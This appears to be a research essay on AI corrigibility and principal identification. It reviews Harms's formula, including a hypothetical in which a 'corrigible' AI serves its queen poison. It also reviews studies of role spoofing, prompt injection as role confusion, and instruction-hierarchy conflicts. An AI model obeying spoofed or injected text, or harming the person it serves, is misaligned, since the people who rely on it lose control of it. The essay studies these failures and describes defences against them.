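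The queen's dinner shows why. Suppose her order now states her exact score for every dish, and the AI running the kitchen can read her values from her face. The kitchen also stocks a poison worth −100 by almost anyone's values. An obedient AI serves the dish with the highest score in the order, which gives her a power of 80 − 13.3 = 66.7. A second AI obeys any order that doesn't match the values it reads, and serves poison whenever the two match.

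In the first term of the formula, the order comes from the queen's own values, but the AI reads the random ones. The two almost never match, so she gets her pizza. In the second term, both the order and the reading come from the random values, so they match and the AI serves poison. Her power is now 80 − (−100) = 180. But a real queen's orders do match her values, so she gets the poison.

Harms considered deleting the formula's second term. Without it, the AI might respond to an ambiguous order by gathering power for whatever purposes most values would favor. He kept the formula only as a cautionary tale, though he still thinks corrigibility is a promising goal.

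### Learning the principal from examples

Harms's plan relies mainly on training an AI with well-chosen examples, not on the formula, because he trusts people to spot bad behavior in concrete situations more than he trusts an equation. The AI would first learn a world model from a large body of text or video. It would then learn from episodes in which a principal gives instructions and an assistant responds well. For example, a principal might ask over chat for the assistant to fetch an apple in the game Minecraft. Researchers would gradually introduce unfamiliar situations, look for failures and add them to the training. By the end, the AI should recognize its principal through many kinds of sensor, without anyone having defined "principal".

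Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, turned this into a research agenda. It would compare six ways for a language model to maintain its understanding of the principal:

- the history of a long conversation
- a written description placed before each conversation
- changes to the model's weights
- a learned vector that conditions the model and keeps updating
- an external memory
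- some combination of these.

The planned tests cover accuracy, stability, ease of updating and resistance to manipulation, but the agenda contains no results. Its training methods include rewards based on a formal measure, as Harms had not yet withdrawn his. All six options store information about the principal, but a system could still load Alice's file while Bob is typing.

Examples could be enough. If people are natural latents, a good world model will already contain something close to "Alice", and training only has to attach the goal to it. Harms also argues that an AI that is mostly corrigible will let its principal fix the remaining flaws. That argument works for mistakes about how to treat the principal, but not for mistakes about who the principal is, because an AI that has taken Bob as its principal instead of Alice will eagerly accept corrections from Bob.

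The main objection is that the training examples fit too many concepts. Suppose that in every training episode Alice types the messages, they arrive through the same channel, and they sound like her. "Obey Alice", "obey whoever uses this channel" and "obey text that sounds like this" all fit the data perfectly. The sample stories in Potham and Harms's agenda call one character "the principal", so a model trained on them learns what to do for that character but not how to identify the principal.

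MIRI researchers have defended formal work with an analogy to arithmetic. Someone who knows that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, but not what addition is in general, will struggle to choose good examples for teaching it or to test whether a learner has understood. Harms now partly agrees. He expects that without a better theory of minds, researchers will remove the visible signs of trouble long before they remove the trouble itself. But his own formula shows that a definition can fail just as badly, and nobody has a correct one.

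### What language models represent about their users

Researchers can at least check what today's language models have learned about the people they talk to, often by using a linear probe. This is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

The most detailed recent study is *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* by Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026). They studied 13 user attributes, including continent, gender, education and trust in AI, in three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. For each of about 58,000 conversations and prompts, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and added these to a second copy of the model, which saw the question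 but not the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first.

Probes could read the attributes from the 128 numbers almost as well as from the full activations, which contain 32 times as many. To test whether the numbers affected the model's output, Holmov and colleagues shifted them, for example from "male" towards "female". In Llama this flipped the model's answer about the user in 78 percent of trials, compared with 21 percent for a shift computed from the full activations and 13 percent for a random shift of the same size. Shifting the numbers also changed other output, such as the protagonist of a story. But the edits were imprecise, and flipped answers about the 12 other attributes 37 percent of the time on average.

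Earlier probes mostly relied on users who describe themselves. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained one probe for each attribute at each layer, with an extra category for "no information", and used them to examine how the model represented the user at the introduction and after one, three and six more rounds. When Holmov and colleagues trained probes of this type on explicit cues, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar text from Llama but only 0.43 on natural conversations. A probe that detects a user's statement that she is a woman may therefore not detect what the model infers about gender when the user doesn't mention it.

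In all these tests, the answer counted as correct is the model's own description of the user, which may be false. A profile also doesn't necessarily identify one person, because Alice and a colleague with the same education, income and manner could produce nearly the same 128 numbers.

### Whose words are these?

A language model receives everything as one stream of text. The software around it divides the stream into messages and labels each one with a role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person in the conversation, or "tool" for web pages and files the model has fetched. Developers train models to rank these sources, so that an instruction from the user takes priority over one on a web page.

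Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested whether models keep track of role labels. They picked a few words that occurred only once in a conversation, asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result, and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the correct answer. In one condition, the content was misleading because a single message contained text originally from several roles. In the other, the messages contained random web text, so the content gave no clue to the role, but some of the formatting resembled the start of a new message.

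The models made different mistakes. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading formatting did. GPT-5.4 erred more often on content. Qwen3.5-27B failed completely in both conditions, and training it on one kind of mistake barely helped with the other. Yet a simple rule always gives the right answer: find the last genuine message marker and read the label after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer network could implement this rule. Ordinary conversations do little to teach it to a model, because style, formatting and label nearly always agree.

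In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on models' activations. They used identical passages of web text under each of five labels, so that the probes could learn only what the label changes. They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When users' messages carried the "tool" label, the probes still gave them a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text and at most a 20 percent probability of being tool text. In a conversation about gardening, the probes gave passages that sounded like the model's private reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83 percent with no labels and 85 percent with the wrong ones.

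Ye and colleagues conclude that models identify a speaker by how the text sounds. Edelman and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong as a general rule, because formatting also misled models when the content gave no clue to the speaker.

Edelman and colleagues also built a detector from role probes. It compares a message's true label, which the software always has, with the probe's output and flags any mismatch. Their probes, trained on conversations made of random tokens, did better than three alternatives at false-alarm rates of up to 1 percent. This method works because the software records which channel a message came through, but it has no record of who was typing.

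### When a signal is readable but does little

A model could correctly represent who is speaking and still obey the wrong speaker. Behavioral tests alone can't distinguish this from confusion about who is speaking. *ASIDE* (2025) used one such test, which has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and the data it applies to. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the original instruction or the data, and a model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction only when it isn't in the data. A low score doesn't show whether the model mistook data for an instruction or recognized it as data and complied anyway.

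In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined both behavior and activations. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as answering in a data format and answering in plain prose, and put one in the system message and the other in the user's. When either demand appeared alone, all eight models followed it at least 94 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 96 percent.

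A probe on Llama's activations, read just before it replied, predicted which side would win with an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Predicting from only the demands and the style of the prompts gave 0.80. But on a subset of four conflicts, pushing the activations along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13.2 to 15.6 percent. Pushing along the average direction of four separate probes raised it to 53.0 percent. So the model's choice need not depend on a direction that predicts the winner. The interventions covered one small model and demands about format and wording, so the results may not generalize to an emergency stop.

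In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied how instructions were delivered, noting that a change in an instruction's source usually also changes its position, role and label. They scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models across 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five incompatible instructions. When a policy that came first, in the system message, conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while gpt-oss mostly followed the policy when it acted.

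*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when it was in a different language from the lower-ranked one, with an average gain of 3 percentage points. The language did not affect the ranking, so these models seem to use a change of language as a clue to where one source ends and another begins.

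### A label marks a channel

Suppose a language model runs the factory and Alice stops it by typing "stop" in a chat window. If she leaves the window open and Bob sits down, his messages correctly carry the "user" label. A model that passed all of these tests would obey him just as it obeyed her, so any deployed system that relies on the label alone faces case E. A model that attends to writing style might notice that Bob writes differently, but it might also obey a web page that sounds like Alice.

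The label can be correct in other cases too. Alice may paste in a colleague's email that contains the words "stop the machinery", without having decided anything, much as she falls onto the button in case B. A program that controls her keyboard, like the robot arm in case C, also produces text labelled "user". In case D, she types the order herself because the AI has deceived her. In case F, a profile read from today's conversation would describe the reshaped Alice but not show who reshaped her.

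Under Harms's proposal, the person typing may not be the principal. A company could be the principal and tell the AI to assist its customers, whom Harms calls users. The "system" label doesn't identify the company either, because it shows only that text came through the developer's channel, and anyone with access can write there. None of these studies tested whether a model could tell apart two people using the same channel.
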